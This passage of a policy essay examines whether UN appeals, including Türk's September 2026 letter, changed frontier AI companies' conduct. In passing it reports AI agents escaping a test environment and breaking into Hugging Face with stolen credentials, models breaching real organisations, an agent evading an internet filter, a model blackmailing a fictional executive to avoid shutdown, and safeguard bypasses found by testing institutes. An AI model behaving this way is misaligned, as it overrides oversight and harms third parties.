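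He repeated the request in Geneva on 6 July, when he opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, also called for an AI Child Safety Pledge covering any system that a child can reach. It has three rules:

- No company should deploy such a system without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight.
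- Companies must keep their AI from producing sexual images of children, and must find, report and take down any that appear.
- When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

Companies had already accepted parts of Guterres's pledge. In April 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others adopted principles on preventing AI-generated sexual images of children, drawn up with Thorn, a child protection charity. American law already required online services to report such images once they knew of them. On distress, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company. The lawsuit is a more plausible cause of that change than anything the UN had said. The new element in the pledge was independent oversight of testing before release,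 which companies would also find hardest to claim they already had.

A day after Guterres's speech, UN agencies launched a coalition for children's rights in the age of AI. Seventeen countries and the European Commission had joined, and technology companies are among the participants, according to allAfrica's *New Coalition Puts Children's Rights At the Centre of the AI Age*. The organisers must have been recruiting governments well before the speech, so it did not produce the coalition. Members agreed to share evidence and to involve children in the design and oversight of AI, which is different from accepting the three rules. There seems to be no list of companies that have signed the pledge itself.

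Guterres told the delegates that frontier systems needed common baselines and common methods for evaluating risk, which only governments acting together could provide. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he was still urging states to develop a multilateral framework within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). When he announced the two requests to companies, he named nobody to check whether the companies complied, so both requests could lapse after he leaves office at the end of December 2026 unless his successor takes them up.

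### Appeals from people outside government

Scientists and retired politicians who hold no office have made similar appeals. The best known is the letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published on 22 March 2023. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said that the pause should be "public and verifiable" and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

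No laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. For several months, OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the letter asked, but Altman described this as an existing plan and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Its first model, released in November 2023, was weaker than GPT-4, so he did not technically break the letter's terms.

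The letter had more success with politicians. In April 2023 a group of European Parliament members working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, and called for a world summit on AI. Britain held one in November. Other people had also been pressing for such a meeting, so the letter was at most a contributing cause. The six months it had proposed for a pause ended in September 2023.

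The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, was addressed to governments rather than technology companies. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and staff of leading AI companies, asked states to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The organisers gave examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that copy themselves without human control, but left the choice of limits to governments.

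States are about to miss that deadline. The talks that Guterres requested in Barbados have not yet produced a text, and the risk management framework he asked for might not prohibit anything. Talks on autonomous weapons began more than a decade earlier, yet governments agreed in November 2026 only to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

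On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders took up parts of the idea, calling for mandatory testing before deployment and asking UN members to explore an institution that would act when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that they did not define the thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group that helped organise the Red Lines campaign, said the Paris Call lacked teeth.

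The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other retired leaders, published a declaration with eleven AI specialists and public figures on 27 March 2026. In it, they asked governments to manage AI "with an urgency that reflects both scientific evidence and public concern". *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) calls for urgent action on peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment. It also calls for a more inclusive global dialogue on AI governance. Governments held such a dialogue in Geneva just over three months later, but the UN General Assembly had already scheduled it in August 2025. The declaration sets no deadline and proposes no particular law, so it contains nothing that a government could clearly have failed to do by December 2026.

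Two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed all three documents. Over three years, they went from asking companies to pause for a fixed period to asking governments, in general terms, to act urgently. They may have concluded that companies would not stop when asked. The AI company employees who wrote their own letter in July 2026 differed from them in that their employers depend on their work.

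### Which requests can outsiders check?

These appeals differ a great deal in how easily an outsider could tell whether anybody had complied.

| Request | What an outsider can look at | What remains open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Twitter's data open through its APIs | Whether researchers can get in, and at what price | How much access is enough |
| Resist unjustified government demands | Records of demands and replies, if the company publishes them | Which demands are unjustified |
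| Publish carbon, water and land footprints | The published figures | Whether they are accurate, since the company does the measuring |
| Use renewable energy in every data centre by 2030 | Supply contracts and grid data | Whether matching consumption over a year counts |
| Test systems that children can reach, under independent oversight | Test reports and the overseer's name, if published | How much testing is enough |
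| Pause training above GPT-4 for six months | Company announcements | Which unfinished models would be more powerful |
| Agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | Whether states have signed a text | Whether its enforcement is robust |
| Manage AI with urgency | Nothing definite | Almost everything |

Precise requests did not get better compliance, but the refusals were obvious. Twitter closed its free APIs three months after Türk asked it to keep them open, and no company announced the six-month pause. If a developer published the land footprint of its data centres next year, Guterres could reasonably claim some influence, because few other people have asked for that figure.

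A deadline helps only if it is soon enough. If the deadline for powering data centres with renewable energy is 2030, nobody can say before then that a company has missed it, and by then the managers at both the company and the UN may all have changed. Anyone can already check whether a company has committed to the target, so an official who wanted an early answer could ask for a signed pledge by a certain month and publish the names of the companies that sent one.

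General warnings can help get a subject onto the agenda. Guterres recalled that in 2017 only two other leaders mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches. In 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). His warnings were one influence among many, since ChatGPT's release in between also gave governments a reason to discuss AI. Companies can share these leaders' concerns without changing how they test their models.

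## The UN human rights chief's letter of September 2026

Türk announced his letter to AI developers a week before he sent it. On 7 September 2026 he opened a session of the Human Rights Council with a half-hour speech, most of it about wars, repression and discrimination. He spoke about AI for a few minutes, saying he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He said he would write to AI companies in the coming days to urge them to take the steps within their control, according to the UN's transcript, *HRC63* (Türk, 2026).

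Türk gave two examples of AI that he considered too powerful. One was AI that escapes its testing environment. Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* took this as a reference to an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. The other was AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Gizmodo linked this to a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut it down. Türk did not explain how such behaviour could endanger humanity. According to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, a spokeswoman for his office said that failures of powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and also cited the Hugging Face incident.

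The letter came on Monday 14 September, after a busy week of public debate about AI risk. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should keep developing AI but take the time to make sure that safeguards kept up. The following day Donald Trump and other Republicans opposed a slowdown, which had become an issue in the American midterm elections, according to Insider.gr's *ΟΗΕ*. So when Türk wrote to the companies and the US government, company leaders had already said publicly that they wanted to proceed more carefully, and the president had opposed slowing down.

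### What he asked of companies and of states

Türk made three requests to governments and leading AI companies together, according to Mesazhi's *Shefi i OKB-së për të Drejtat e Njeriut thirrje për veprime*, which carried a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. He asked them to:

- set common safety standards;
- carry out continuing assessments of AI's effects on human rights;
- establish independent monitoring.

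He wrote that the leading companies, mostly in China and the United States, had both the responsibility and the ability to reduce the risks without delay, Insider.gr reported. He saw self-regulation as an urgent first step but "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

He asked more of the states that host these companies. He wanted them to make developers report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, to verify what AI systems can do, and to hold companies accountable if they act irresponsibly. He also wanted China and the United States to align their approaches, so that neither would weaken its rules to attract or protect developers. He asked host states to require independent technical checks of systems that can act on their own. A proper check would need access to the model, its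 documentation and the developer's test environment, and only a government can force a company to provide all three.

In his speech, Türk had also asked states to agree on red lines, but press accounts of the letter do not mention them. He may have thought they were too much to ask of companies, or that the speech had already dealt with them.

The letter covered a wide range of harms. Türk warned that failures of AI agents could leave whole populations without drinking water, heating or financial services. He said AI was already speeding up armed conflict and weakening the barriers to weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that the harms were "not hypothetical", citing surveillance, disinformation and the automation of essential services. These harms need different remedies, since a developer can reduce the danger of an agent escaping by securing its test systems, but this doesn't help someone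 whom an automated system has wrongly refused a welfare payment.

None of the reported requests to companies includes a deadline, a capability level or a named test. Türk was more specific with Musk in 2022, when he asked for open research access, among other things. A developer could reply to the new letter that it already belongs to a standards group, assesses its effects on society and lets outsiders test its models, and an outsider would have trouble showing that this fell short of what Türk requested.

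### The accidents and pauses that came first

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI disclosed that two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research system, had escaped an isolated test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to enter Hugging Face's systems.

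METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later published an investigation of how the agents had behaved. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The developer had lost control of the systems it was testing, which is a more concrete reason for caution than a letter from Türk could provide.

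According to Anadolu, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. Meta and other companies reported similar incidents.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and engineers reward those they want it to repeat. Axios reported the pause along with OpenAI's plans to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release.

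Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Türk had not yet given his speech, so neither company was responding to it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the date allows |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Türk later cited it |
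| 28 July | AI company employees publish a letter on "pacing" AI development | Türk's speech and letter did not cause it |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches by its models | Türk's speech and letter did not cause it |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Türk's speech and letter did not cause it |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports pauses of its own | Türk's speech and letter did not cause it |
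| 7 September | Türk speaks to the Human Rights Council and promises a letter | Companies know that a letter is coming |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | The speech could have influenced him, but the letter could not |
| 14 September | Türk sends the letter | |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause | The letter could have contributed |
| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The letter could have contributed |

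Amodei's essay appeared five days after Türk's speech, so he could have written it partly in response. But he had already signed the employees' letter on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported that the signatories asked the American government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Amodei's title used nearly the same phrase. He had evidently settled on the main idea before Türk's speech, though the speech may have affected when he published.

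### Company practice before and after the letter

The developers had already taken some steps on each of Türk's three requests, but the steps were uneven and nearly all voluntary.

**Human rights assessments.** Google, Microsoft and Meta had published human rights policies years earlier that refer to the UN Guiding Principles. Companies founded to build AI had a shorter record on human rights. In May 2026 Amnesty International asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks to human rights from military use of their models. OpenAI replied within a week, while Anthropic had not replied by the time Amnesty International published *Global* (2026). A prompt reply is a minimal response and does not show that a company assesses its models as the Principles require.

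The UN rights office had also just started its voluntary programme with BSR on AI product design. If a developer adopts a due diligence process through that programme, the office could fairly claim some credit, but mainly for months of work with engineers and much less for the September letter. It isn't clear that any frontier developer had changed its human rights assessments by December.

**Common safety standards.** In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops shared safety methods. The companies' safety frameworks still set different thresholds, and each company decides when its own model has crossed one. In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, jointly called for a global effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks, DW reported. They asked frontier developers to build new security tools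 and governments to help pay for local defences. About a week later, Türk asked for stronger collaboration on security in his speech.

After the letter, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers that signed the Paris Call in November. A president hosted each signing. Neither text sets a single capability level at which all the companies must stop.

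**Independent monitoring.** British and American government institutes had tested some models before release since 2024. By September 2026 the American government also had a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supported an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. No law required companies to take part in the testing or the reviews. The framework's terms were confidential, and on 9 September a coalition asked Trump to release the framework and develop it openly, in a letter published by the American advocacy group ARI (2026).

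Amodei went further in his essay, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committing Anthropic to accepting them whether or not its rivals did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match him. An embedded evaluator could see a model during training, when there is still time to change it, whereas an outside tester who receives the finished model a few weeks before release can usually recommend only a delay or extra safeguards. The evaluators' usefulness would depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

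Both pledges were public before Türk sent his letter. It is unclear whether evaluators had started work inside either company by December. If they had, their work fulfilled a promise made by Amodei, though the letter may have made that promise slightly more awkward to break.

### OpenAI's second pause

Judged by dates alone, OpenAI's actions in late September look more like a success for Türk than anything else the companies did that autumn. By 25 September, eleven days after the letter, OpenAI had said it would stop other training and testing of its most capable models, and would stop running them with tools. Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

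OpenAI gave other reasons. According to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report, an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the rest. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Both accounts attribute the pause to incidents involving OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. As for GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks and systems in internal tests.

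A company may leave outside pressure out of its explanation, so these statements do not settle the matter. Comparing September with August gives better evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused training, strengthened its controls and then resumed, although there was no letter then. The September pause followed the same pattern of stopping after an accident. It also does not closely match what Türk requested. He asked for standards, human rights assessments and monitoring, and no account of the letter includes a request that any company stop training.

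The letter may still have made managers a little more cautious. They may have read that the UN's human rights chief regarded escaping AI as too powerful, and another escape within a week would have been embarrassing. But senators, journalists, a former Anthropic researcher and OpenAI's competitors were making the same point, and several of them could do the company more damage. Without a document or witness from inside OpenAI, there is no good reason to think the letter played more than a very small part in the decision.

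### Why the letter had little to work with

The decision rule set out earlier gives a similar answer, and most of its terms can be estimated without knowing what the companies did next. The information in the letter had almost no value to the companies, since Türk was citing their own accidents. Those accidents had already strained their reputations, and customers who stayed with a company after it broke into Hugging Face probably wouldn't leave in large numbers because it ignored a UN official.

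The likelihood of a legal penalty depended mainly on the US government, and the president had just come out against a slowdown. The letter might have made a penalty more likely in Europe or South Korea, whose progress on regulation Türk had praised in his speech. But he had directed his requests at the states that host frontier developers, mainly the United States and China.

The letter looked more likely to help the companies coordinate, because Türk wrote to them together and in public, but the American companies already knew that their competitors were also worried. Two days before the letter, Altman and Musk had publicly supported Amodei, and leaders at Google had also expressed agreement. Chinese developers were not part of that exchange. Türk may have added something there, because a UN official can call on both American and Chinese developers without competing with either.

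That would have been useful, given how the Chinese press reacted to the essay. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's appeal a tactic for keeping America's technological lead and linked it to his support for tighter export controls on China, according to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*. China's foreign ministry called for cooperation instead of confrontation. A Chinese company could dismiss Amodei as a rival with an obvious interest, but that objection does not apply to Türk, who has criticised both governments. There is no sign yet that a Chinese developer has acted on his letter.

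### The Security Council and Türk's November remarks

On 23 September, nine days after the letter, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported that they told its members AI could be a risk to everyone. Unlike the Human Rights Council, the Security Council can adopt decisions that bind states. But the United States can veto those decisions, and its representative rejected new global governance structures for AI.

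This meeting exposed a weakness in Türk's approach, which was to ask states to turn the companies' good intentions into duties. Two of the most important companies went to the UN and described the danger themselves, but the government with the most power over them still declined to support an international system. Persuading these two developers was evidently not enough. Trump took the same position in November, saying in Shenzhen that "we do not want any global regulation" of AI, according to Key4biz's Italian report *ONU* (2026).

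Türk returned to the subject on 19 November at the RightsX Summit in Geneva. According to The Straits Times, he said five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and compared how they governed it to the Middle Ages, with "no checks, no balances, no participation, and no accountability". La Nación's *La IA está siendo gobernada de una manera “medieval”, denuncia la ONU* (2026) reproduced a social media post in which he called for "democratizing AI". He mentioned that he had written to frontier companies but, as far as the press reported, did not describe any reply or credit any company with acting.

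No company appears to have answered Türk publicly, but some may have replied privately or sent someone to meet his staff. OpenAI's answer to Amnesty is known because Amnesty published it. If Türk has received replies, he could make his next appeal more effective by publishing them with the senders' permission, along with a list of the companies that did not reply.

In the same speech he said that a bottle of milk cannot reach a shop without layers of tests and rules. The comparison is good, but it supports legislation, since dairies test milk because of rules rather than letters from officials. He also suggested giving AI the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its task. Anthropic had done something close to this by 2023, when it published the written principles it used to train Claude and named the Declaration as one of their sources. Claude models have since broken into other organisations'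 systems, so including the Declaration among a model's principles is not a sufficient safeguard.

### Did the companies influence Türk?

There is better evidence that the industry influenced Türk than that he influenced the industry. He said he shared the insiders' concerns. His two examples came from incidents and tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September he welcomed Amodei's proposal. In November he complained that there were no common rules "to pace or steer" AI, using the word "pace", which Amodei and the July signatories had already made familiar.

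The essay and the letter overlap considerably. Amodei called for outside evaluation, coordination among companies and cooperation between governments, while Türk asked for independent monitoring, common standards and action through multilateral institutions. If a developer does any of these things, the letter is no better an explanation than Amodei's essay, which came first and which the developer's own chief executive may have endorsed.

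Türk seems to have taken the fear of losing control of very capable systems from the industry and added it to requests his office was already making. The office's June report had called for human rights due diligence, independent audits and regulation of developers several weeks before the Hugging Face attack. He also criticised the companies more harshly than an ally would. In the September speech he said that delay benefited only "the massive tech companies, their owners and enablers", and that the freedom they talked about was little more than freedom to exploit people's data.

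The industry's own warnings may have been partly self-interested. Strict rules could protect the companies already ahead, because a large developer can afford evaluators and lawyers that a small competitor might struggle to pay for. In July Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Amodei responded by calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Still, less distillation would help Anthropic compete with cheaper rivals, whether or not it improved safety.

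There could also be political reasons. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters, while it was facing criticism over Hugging Face. A company in that position may prefer one national law that it helped shape over a collection of stricter state laws. Talking about dangers that are years away may also divert attention from the people its products are harming now.

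This account explains only some of the companies' behaviour. OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, the income from a new model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. More than 1,100 employees had signed the July letter on the day it appeared, and most of them would not personally gain much from a rule that hampered a competitor. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the ability to slow down later with support from a third party. They could sincerely want this even if their employers would profit from it.

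The companies' motives matter for judging Türk's influence because they gave up little by agreeing with him where he asked for what they already wanted. His requests that offer a leading developer no advantage over its rivals could be a better test. One is mandatory reporting of serious incidents, since the leaders have had the most embarrassing ones. Another is human rights due diligence on a frontier model before its release, with the results made public even when they are unflattering. Amodei's three steps did not include it, and few people outside the human rights field have been asking for it. If a developer published such an assessment in 2027, using the method that Türk's office recommends, it would be the first change in practice better explained by his letter than by the accidents.

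## Private letters and confidential findings

Türk and Guterres made their appeals in public, but other officials approach companies in private first. The UN's independent human rights experts send a company allegations and ask for an explanation, while government testing institutes show a developer's engineers a weakness they can reproduce. The published cases suggest that engineers often fix the weakness, but that companies rarely answer the experts.

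### How a communication works

A communication from the Human Rights Council's experts goes through five stages, whether they send it to a company or a government.

1. **Allegation.** A victim, lawyer or campaign group sends information to the UN rights office, usually through an online form. Staff check that it is credible, detailed enough and within an expert's mandate, according to ISHR's *requesting a communication*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights, which trains activists to use the UN system. The teams are small, and ISHR (2026) warns that they do not act on every submission.
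2. **Letter.** The experts set out what they have heard, without ruling on whether it is true, and ask questions. They send a letter of allegation about harm that has reportedly happened, an urgent appeal if it is continuing or about to happen, or an "other letter" if their concern is a law, policy or practice.
3. **Confidential period.** The company normally has 60 days to answer before anyone else sees the letter. For a letter about a law, policy or practice it has only 48 hours, and ISHR notes that the shorter period also applies when an expert plans a press release.
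4. **Publication.** The UN puts the letter in a public database, along with any reply.
5. **Follow-up.** The experts can write again, raise the matter with a government or speak to the press.

In 2023 the experts sent 723 communications, 621 of them jointly. When they write to a company, they often write to its home government at the same time.

Some replies are not published. Logan (2022), in *Countries Hiding Responses Sent to UN Experts*, reported that the database had begun to show a notice of confidentiality in place of some replies. These included replies from four governments and one company, the tobacco firm Imperial Brands. In such a case the public can see that the company replied but can't judge the reply.

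### How often companies reply

*Facts and figures with regard to the special procedures in 2023* (UN Human Rights Council, 2024) counts replies by addressee. Two later Council reports do the same for shorter periods. One covers the spring of 2024, and the other, *Communications sent by the special procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2025), covers the following winter. The UN groups companies with international organisations, armed groups and other non-state bodies.

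| Letters sent | To companies and other non-state bodies | Answered | To states | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 163 | 58 (36%) | 560 | 233 (42%) |
| March–May 2024 | 76 | 22 (29%) | 142 | 68 (48%) |
| December 2024–February 2025 | 26 | 7 (27%) | 144 | 53 (37%) |

Companies and other non-state bodies together answered about a third of the letters they received, and states answered about two-fifths. The gap is smaller than one might expect, since states have ratified human rights treaties and companies have not. It nearly disappears for 2023 among addressees on the UN's list of businesses, which includes a few development banks and armed groups. Those addressees answered about 55 of 134 letters, or 41%.

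The lower figures for 2024 may reflect who received the letters more than any change in companies' willingness to reply. That spring, the experts wrote to many arms manufacturers and fund managers, most of whom did not answer. The counts also stop at a fixed date, so companies that reply later are counted as not replying. The UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025) reports a reply rate of about 47% for all of 2024 but gives no separate figure for companies.

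Technology companies have a mixed record of answering these letters. In 2023 Amazon replied, as did NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content. Google and TikTok did not reply, and Telegram ignored two letters. NSO was under American sanctions at the time, so a reply is not a reliable sign that a company respects human rights.

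The developers' home government isn't a reliable alternative. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, answered seven of the nine letters it received in the spring of 2024. It answered none of the ten the experts sent between December 2024 and February 2025, a period that included Donald Trump's return to office.

### Letters to technology companies

On 18 April 2024 the Working Group on Business and Human Rights and several special rapporteurs wrote to Meta, X, Google and Telegram about the war in Gaza. They had received allegations that hate speech and incitement were spreading on the companies' services while moderators censored Palestinian voices. They asked each company to clarify the alleged cases and describe its human rights due diligence, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN experts urge X (formerly Twitter), Meta, Telegram & Google*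 (2024). The experts also wrote to the American and Emirati governments.

The letters became public on 16 June. Google was the first to reply. Meta replied on 29 August, more than four months after the experts wrote and too late for the UN's count, in which it is listed as not having replied. X and Telegram had not answered by the end of July. Some of the four companies had also ignored earlier requests from the Working Group. When the Resource Centre asked Google and Meta about due diligence in conflict zones, Google ignored it and Meta sent a response that the centre considered too general. Google may have taken a UN letter more seriously than one from a non-governmental organisation, but one case isn't enough to show that.

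Mary Lawlor, the special rapporteur on human rights defenders, wrote to X Corp on 30 December 2025. She was concerned that X had not said whether its policies took account of people who use the platform to document abuses or campaign for rights. She asked six questions:

- how X restricts posts by human rights defenders, and how it keeps automated moderation from doing so unfairly;
- how it stops opponents from getting defenders suspended through false complaints;
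- how it handles government demands to remove posts or accounts;
- how it detects and responds to harassment and smear campaigns against defenders;
- how it works with civil society, and how recent changes at the company had affected this;
- whether it had assessed the effects of its content moderation on human rights.

The UN published the letter after 48 hours because it concerned company policy. X had not replied when the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders published the *X Corp* summary. Lawlor also recommended that X adopt a human rights policy and re-establish a team with human rights expertise. Musk had dismissed the previous team three years earlier, shortly before Türk's open letter of November 2022.

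By then X belonged to a frontier AI developer, Musk's xAI, which had bought it in March 2025. But Lawlor asked only about the social network and the use of AI to moderate it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear among the addressees for 2023, the spring of 2024 or the winter of 2024–25. Google and Meta do, though their 2024 letters were about content on their platforms. The experts may have written to a developer about its models in the months between those periods or since February 2025, but any such letter has attracted very little attention.

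The procedure does not fit frontier risks well, because it usually starts with a person who says that a company has harmed them, and nobody can yet file a complaint about an accident that a future model might cause. The experts could avoid this problem by sending an "other letter", which requires no victim. A developer's safety framework is a company policy, so an expert could ask who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, and what happened the last time one did. The letter would be public two days later, and the developer would find it hard to answer the second question vaguely.

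### A reply and a change are different things

The UN counts a reply as substantive if it at least partly addresses the allegations or clarifies the facts. The UN Human Rights Council has explained that a substantive reply does not mean the company or state has acted in line with human rights law.

OpenAI's answer to the letter that Amnesty International sent it and Anthropic on 5 May 2026 is a good example, because the whole text is public. OpenAI (2026) wrote that military use of AI was becoming unavoidable and that the question was how to limit the harm. It said its usage policies forbid customers to use its services for war crimes, torture or mass domestic surveillance. It then described three limits in its agreement with the US Department of War:

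- no mass domestic surveillance;
- no directing of autonomous weapons systems;
- no high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI added that, besides the contract, it would rely on its own staff to help oversee the work and on technical controls to block prohibited requests. Some of these commitments are specific enough for a critic to test. But OpenAI had made them before Amnesty wrote, and it named nothing it would now do differently. It also didn't say whether it had assessed the effects of this work on people's rights, or mention the UN Guiding Principles.

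Anthropic's silence is just as hard to interpret. In February 2026 it had fallen out with the same department because it would not drop its own limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute put government business at risk. Ranking the two companies by their replies to Amnesty would miss this. The replies are reasonable evidence of how each company handles correspondence, and perhaps of how busy its policy staff were at the time.

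Amnesty got a signed statement from OpenAI of what the company says it forbids, which is often the most that letter writers get. Journalists and campaigners can compare the statement with any later account of how the military used the models.

### What testing institutes find

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before and after release, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. Their staff try to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. If they succeed, they tell the developer how they did it and usually tell no one else.

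In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described some of the results. OpenAI said the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who also misled the model could have used the flaws to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its rules and further trained the systems that screen requests.

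Anthropic gave both institutes access to its safeguards at several stages of development. The institutes found ways around them, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses. One finding was serious enough that Anthropic restructured the safeguards, because a patch for that method alone would have left related methods open.

The evidence that outside officials caused a change is much stronger in these cases than for any UN letter. The institute reported a particular fault, and the developer then repaired it. A change in the law or public mood would not explain why engineers altered that piece of software that day. The developer's own testers might have found the same flaws eventually, so the institutes may only have made some repairs happen sooner. But even a repair made a week sooner matters if a criminal could have found the flaw in the meantime.

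The decision rule set out earlier explains the difference. A finding of this kind gives a company valuable new information, and many of the repairs are cheap, whereas Türk's letter contained almost nothing the companies didn't already know. A developer also has a commercial reason to fix a flaw in its product, whatever it thinks of human rights or the government.

A model can remain insecure after its developer repairs individual weaknesses. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found a general method of getting past the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also reported that its experts needed more than seven hours to find such a method for biological misuse in one model, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. Developers had several reasons to strengthen these safeguards, including their own safety frameworks, so the institute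 can claim only part of the credit.

### Would a developer withhold a model?

The repairs described in September 2025 did not require a company to give up a product. In October 2026, members of a UK parliamentary committee asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do in a harder case, if the AI Security Institute or an intelligence agency warned them that a model was dangerous.

Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would look into such a warning immediately and give it the highest priority. OpenAI could pause the training or deployment of a model it controlled, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith, for Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence that the model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish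 account of the hearing, also reported that other companies may run a model on their own infrastructure, where its developer can't always switch it off.

Anthropic's promise was firmer than OpenAI's, since Booth-Smith described what Anthropic would do and Duff Gordon only what OpenAI could do. But Anthropic did not say who would decide whether evidence is convincing. If its own managers decide, they would weigh the government's evidence against the income from a model that customers already use. Neither company can recall a model once people have downloaded it, as they can with the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025.

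These statements were voluntary, though a politician can quote them to the companies later. They also indicate what kind of official the companies expect to listen to. The members asked about agencies that can test a model or hold secret intelligence about its users. A UN human rights official normally has neither the means to test a model nor such intelligence, so an official who wanted a model withheld would do better to persuade one of these agencies to test it than to write to the developer.

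### Quiet work through B-Tech

The UN rights office also reaches companies in a less adversarial way, through its B-Tech project, which began in 2019. The project helps technology companies apply the Guiding Principles and brings them together to compare methods. Staff who would not discuss a failure in reply to a letter of allegation may describe it to people doing the same job at other companies.

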